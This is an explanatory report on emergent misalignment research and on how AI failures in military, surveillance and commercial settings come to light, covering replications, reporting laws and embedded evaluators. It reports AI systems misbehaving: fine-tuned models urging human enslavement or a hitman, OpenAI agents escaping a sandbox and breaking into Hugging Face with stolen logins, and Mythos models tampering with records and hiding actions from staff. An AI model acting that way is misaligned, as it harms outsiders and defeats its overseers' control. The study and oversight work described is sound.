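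The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another AI model to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that someone who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

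Betley and colleagues also trained models on three other datasets to find the cause. One contained secure code, another taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and the third contained the same insecure code, but in response to users who had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. None of these produced similar misbehaviour. They therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. A malicious assistant would secretly give users insecure code, so a model trained to do this may learn to act maliciously in general.

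The 20% figure probably overstates how widespread the effect was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they chose in advance, the rate was 6%.

### How well the finding has held up

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, compared the two, and repeated the experiment with different random settings. Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned both times. Those two had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, so the effect may need a large model.

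Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced broad misalignment, the researchers could have stopped early, kept at least 90% of the new skill and had no significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because in the model they studied the coding skill was still improving as the misalignment grew. Schreiber and Goldstein tested many more models, so their result is more encouraging for anyone customising one.

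Other replications are mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study of open models by Dickson that found misalignment rates well below 1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

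The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples, including bad financial advice and insecure code, and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour. They measured the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. If a model deceives people in 50% of its answers before and 75% after, Δ is 0.5, because it has moved halfway towards deceiving them every time.

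Deception rose in every model, with an average change ranging from 0.001 in the least susceptible to 0.565 in the most. The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but in one of them the fine-tuning method may not have reached the parts that mattered. The most susceptible model also became less capable, which may explain some of its score. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the change in deception, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters, so they could not test for a threshold above 200 billion.

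The effect is therefore real but far from universal, and a careful developer can often avoid it. It is harder to tell whether a particular model has it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for the answers in a programming format that resembled the insecure examples, the rate rose to 22.3%.

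### Would military or surveillance training do the same?

During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, several writers warned that customising a model for military use could have a similar effect. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that trying to build an AI that obeys every order risks emergent misalignment. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* described a scenario in which an "amoral version of Claude" develops a toxic personality and misbehaves in unexpected ways.

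*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, a post on LessWrong, describes a small test of the idea. The researchers made three sets of 3,000 questions with bad answers. The answers in two sets encouraged people to neglect privacy, one mildly and one strongly, and those in the third encouraged rash independent action. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model (6.9 billion parameters) on each set.

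| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| Mild neglect of privacy | 0.25% |
| Strong neglect of privacy | 11.25% |
| Rash independent action | 0% |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning a model for mass surveillance could make it broadly misaligned. Their evidence is weak because the training answers were bad advice, such as leaving two-factor authentication off, whereas a surveillance agency would train a model to find and follow people. The strong result is closer to earlier findings about harmful medical or financial advice. The third set did not involve weapons, so its result is little evidence about them either way.

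The experiments with insecure code offer some reassurance, because an agency would normally state openly what it wanted from the model, as the users did when they asked for insecure code to teach a class. When Betley and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests, the models did not become broadly misaligned. This is evidence against Schreiber and Goldstein's worry that a defence ministry might create a deceptive model just by training it to refuse less often. Such training makes misuse easier, but it probably does not make the model malicious.

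That reassurance has limits. When Dubiński and colleagues retested the training in which users openly asked for insecure code, they found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 on questions that resembled the training requests. An agency would ask its customised model such questions every day, so the model might pass a standard safety test and then misbehave in the work the agency had trained it to do.

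An agency may not need to fine-tune a model. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's two exceptions limited how the department could use Claude and were not built into it, so dropping them would not have changed the model. But he also quotes an Axios report that officials had considered forcing Anthropic to adapt its model "without any safeguards", which could have required new training.

In the hypothetical example, the agency's failure rate would have to rise tenfold, from 6 to 60 per million actions, to give it an even chance of having the first failure. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 20% on the selected questions, so a tenfold rise is conceivable. But a misaligned answer in a chat differs from a harmful action at work, and no public experiment uses real military or surveillance data.

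## Who would notice a failure, and who would be told

Other users learn nothing from a failure unless someone notices it and tells them. The invented example of the developer, the security agency and the public can include both steps. Let d be the chance that someone at an institution detects a failure, and s the chance that outsiders then learn of it. The institution's failures become public at the rate

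v = λ × d × s

Suppose the developer detects half of its failures, because it monitors its agents, and discloses 40% of those. The agency detects 30% and discloses 2% of those. Members of the public recognise 20% of the failures they encounter, but 90% of those become public, because anyone can post a screenshot.

| Institution | Failures per month | Detected | Disclosed | Share of all failures | Share of disclosed failures |
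|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 10 | 4 | 61% | 69% |
| Security agency | 3 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 9% | 0.3% |
| The public | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 30% | 31% |

The agency has 9% of the failures but only about 0.3% of the ones that outsiders hear about. On average, outsiders would hear about one of its failures every four and a half years or so, or about one in 167. The 2% disclosure rate is a guess, but even if the agency disclosed 20% of the failures it detected, its share of disclosed failures would be only 3%.

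### What a quiet record is worth

Each of the agency's actions is three times as likely to fail as the developer's, but the agency would look 11 times safer to anyone who judged by public reports. For every million actions, outsiders would hear of 0.036 failures at the agency and 0.4 at the developer.

A complete absence of reports is weak evidence too. If disclosures arrive at random at the rate v, the chance of hearing nothing for a time t is

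P(silence) = e^(−vt)

An agency with three failures a month has an 81% chance of going a year without a public one. An agency ten times safer has a 98% chance, so a year without a public failure is weak evidence that an agency is the safer kind. Someone who initially thought both kinds equally likely should put the chance of the safer kind at 55% after one such year, and would need about 15 such years to reach 95%. Among public users in the example, about 22 failures a year would be disclosed. If a year passed without any, the model would almost certainly have improved.

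### How failures come out

People affected by a failure can report it only if they know that a machine was involved. Robert Williams learned that face recognition had led to his arrest because a detective accidentally revealed it. If an AI agent damages a foreign government's network, officials there may not know who attacked it, let alone whether the agent was following orders.

Outside testers need a copy of the system, or at least permission to use it. Researchers could buy access to commercial speech recognition and measure its errors, but they could not test the NSA's. The government's own testers now see unreleased models but publish little of what they find.

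American courts can force an ordinary company to hand over records, but they have often deferred to the government on secrets. In 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to release its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. A daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described an engine fire and neglected maintenance but gave no technical details of the secret equipment. Judges later rejected the families' claim of fraud because information about the bomber itself could have seemed sensitive at the time. People also have to show that they were affected before they can sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency would intercept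 their calls.

Inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within, can read secret records. Most of what the public knows about the Mayfield case comes from the Justice Department's inspector general. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Defence Department's inspector general on national security grounds, though he must explain why to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

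Allies are more independent. The Spanish police exposed the Mayfield error because they had their own evidence. Leaks don't require permission, but they can come more than ten years late, as they did with the NSA's speech tools.

### The Patriot shootings

In 2003, American Patriot missiles killed allied and American airmen during a war that journalists were covering, so the American armed forces could not hide it. The Patriot is an air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them largely automatically.

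On 23 March a Patriot battery in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a battery locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at it, believing it was an enemy battery. The following week a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion, of which nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

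These were plain errors, and the conditions made them likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, noted that the coalition flew 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations and an error rate of one in a million, the software would have mistaken an aircraft for a missile twice.

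People inside the armed forces had already detected both main faults, but disclosure failed first within the institution. Aircraft carry a device that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly, and it had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. Earlier tests had also shown that the Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley found that the developers had not fully corrected this, and that the crews operating the weapon were never warned about it in training. Instead, the crews learned a culture of "trusting the system without question".

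The public learned of the shootings quickly but had to wait for an explanation. In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quoted Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, who asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. That July, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing that did not explicitly give the causes, and no investigation report was public yet. Britain published its own summary of the Tornado accident in 2004. The Defense Science Board finished its work in June 2004 but kept the full report secret and posted a short summary on its website the following March. Hawley's review gave the public its first detailed account of the ignored tests in 2007.

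The public waited about four years for a reasonably full explanation, even though three airmen had died, an allied government was asking questions and there were several inquiries. An AI agent that exceeded its orders inside a foreign network would leave no wreckage, and it might tamper with the records, as Mythos 5 did during the British test.

### What developers must report

California has the most detailed American reporting law for frontier models. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

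The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control, or from the theft or alteration of a model's parameters. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than a billion dollars. Finally, even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

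Mythos Preview's attempts to hide its actions from Anthropic's staff might fall into this last category, but the company would be the first to judge whether they had raised the risk enough to qualify. Mythos 5's attack on a software project during the British test probably would not count, because it injured nobody and the agent deceived outsiders rather than its developer. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it would not cover an equally capable model that needed less computing. California's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to change that threshold.

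SB 53 gives officials much more information than it gives the public. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will get an annual report with anonymized totals, the first of which is due in January 2027. A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for the largest companies.

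The gaps are much wider for national security. SB 53 places duties on those who train frontier models, so an agency that only uses one has no reporting duty under it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Where the law strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, the contract prevails. A developer can also remove information from its published documents to protect national security, though it must generally describe what it removed and keep the original for five years.

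New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations the state published in November 2026 for wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a power to order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that the state's two new laws on AI auditing do not require any developer to be audited.

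The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition of a serious incident. A single death can qualify, as can serious property damage or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a company. A developer that sells one model to both the public and an army still has duties for that model, but it cannot report an incident if the army doesn't tell it what happened.

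European police and border forces do not get the same blanket exclusion. The EU AI Act classes many of their tools as high-risk and requires users of such tools to report serious incidents, although police need not hand over sensitive operational data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

### What American agencies must publish

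US federal civilian agencies must list their uses of AI each year. For "high-impact" uses, they must also describe how they tested the system, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risk.

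Agencies can also change a label. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across two years and found that agencies had removed the higher-risk label from 32 of them. Nine of these were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. The usual reason was that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The detective who arrested Robert Williams could have given the same reason, because a witness had picked Williams out of a photo line-up.

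These rules cover the more open part of the government. They do not apply to national security systems, and the Department of War and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish a list. Even without a duty to tell the public, an agency could still report a failure in secret to its own superiors or to Congress.

Congress is considering stronger rules for AI developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None has become law, and all three focus on the companies that build models rather than the agencies that use them.

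### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies have begun to let independent evaluators work inside them, which could make failures more likely to be noticed and disclosed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late. Its main example is an incident OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen login details to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. This happened too early in the model's development for a test of the final version to have caught it.

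In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can remove confidential information. Anthropic says some details could help malicious people and others are commercially sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than omitting the evidence silently, because readers at least know which conclusions they have to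 take on trust, but another company could not check METR's reasoning.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own training or OpenAI's controls. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

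OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing the company to do anything. Both points seem fair. A six-week visit can examine a company's tests, but it will miss most of the rare failures that appear only in long use. Apollo and Transluce will also look at OpenAI's own work, so they would not see what an intelligence agency does with the same model.

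### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A month before OpenAI signed those agreements, a dispute raised doubts about how freely its staff could talk to such evaluators. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what they had done.

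The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. In their letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. They feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

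Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if he meant well, and OpenAI may be unable to describe the breach without revealing those secrets. But the effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right. If they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator would get them fired, they will probably say less, which makes disclosure of a failure less likely.

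SB 53 gives special protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company. The protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

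### Does secrecy weaken its holder?

Secrecy may harm the institution that keeps the secret as well as everyone else. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz, a former chairman of the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory, argued this in his essay *The Weapon of Openness* (1989). The physicist Niels Bohr had said that openness was a democracy's best weapon, and Kantrowitz tried to explain why that might be true of military technology in peacetime.

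Kantrowitz distinguished two kinds of error. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important. A "cherished" error is one that powerful people want to keep for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the critics are few and depend on the same superiors, so the side with more political strength tends to win. He thought this mattered most for ambitious projects, which cannot avoid large mistakes.

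Secrecy also tempts people to hide waste and failure, and he expected the habit to spread as they saw others get away with it. Since this takes time, a new organisation can keep secrets during an emergency without much harm, which is how he explained the success of secret science in the Second World War. He thought some secrets were perfectly reasonable, such as the positions of submarines.

The Patriot's faults fit his account fairly well. Testers had found them, but the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War gave users a reason to trust it and developers no urgent reason to change it. *Security Classification of Information* describes a further harm, which is that officials can lose public trust when they ask citizens to accept a decision because of facts they are not allowed to see. It cites unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout in the 1950s and 1960s.

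The forum essay *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* criticizes Kantrowitz for offering few examples. It also points out that private companies develop most products in secret and many do very well, which is a problem for his theory. A likely answer is that customers eventually test a company's product, whereas a secret weapon may go unused for years. That answer works less well for AI models that a company never releases.

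A commenter on the essay makes the case for secrecy. The NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse, so the damage from secrecy may be steady rather than growing. Nuclear scientists who stopped publishing their results probably helped the Manhattan Project stay ahead of its rivals. The commenter also cites the NSA's knowledge of differential cryptanalysis as a success, but this example is weaker because IBM found the technique independently. He recommends disclosing each discovery in whatever way most favours people who will use it well over those who will misuse it. Often that means publishing it, for instance when nobody could exploit it, but sometimes it means telling only a few chosen people.

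Some secrecy about AI failures is easy to justify. An enemy who learns that a model misidentifies vehicles in snow knows when to move them, and an account of a failed cyberattack may reveal the target. But these are reasons to withhold particular details, not everything learned from the failure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about safety measures is plausibly good in both the short and the long term, but warns that openness about source code and science could intensify a race between developers.

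### Sharing failures without publishing them

Institutions can share reports of failures confidentially, as aviation has done since 1976. Pilots and controllers send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, they have less to fear from reporting mistakes honestly.

An agency could send a similar report to the model's developer or to a government office. The report would state the model's version, task type, permissions and actions, but leave out the target and the purpose. If the agency in the invented example reported half of the failures it detected, the developer would hear of 0.45 a month, 25 times as many as become public. The developer could then fix the model for everyone, including users who never learned where the warning came from. SB 53's reporting system already does part of this,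 since California may pass reports to the federal government, but the state has no duty to warn other developers.

Confidential reports still depend on the agency's willingness to write them. Reviewers with security clearances could check what it left out, much as METR checks Anthropic. They would need access to the records of the model's actions, protection from dismissal by the people they criticise, and the same right as METR to say when someone has withheld important evidence. Otherwise they too could know about a fault and be unable to tell anyone.

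Kantrowitz proposed a cheaper option, running unclassified research alongside secret research and keeping the two entirely separate. He cited public cryptography, where a few outside mathematicians had shown governments that their codes might be weaker than they thought. For AI, university researchers could fine-tune models on invented surveillance or military tasks and publish the results, without learning anything about real operations. An agency would learn little from this about how often its own model fails, but it would know what failures to look for.

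Cleared reviewers could also measure how many failures the agency misses. They could plant harmless ones, such as an agent that opens a file outside its permissions, and count how many the staff notice. If the staff caught 30 of 100, the agency would probably have missed about seven real failures for every three in its records.
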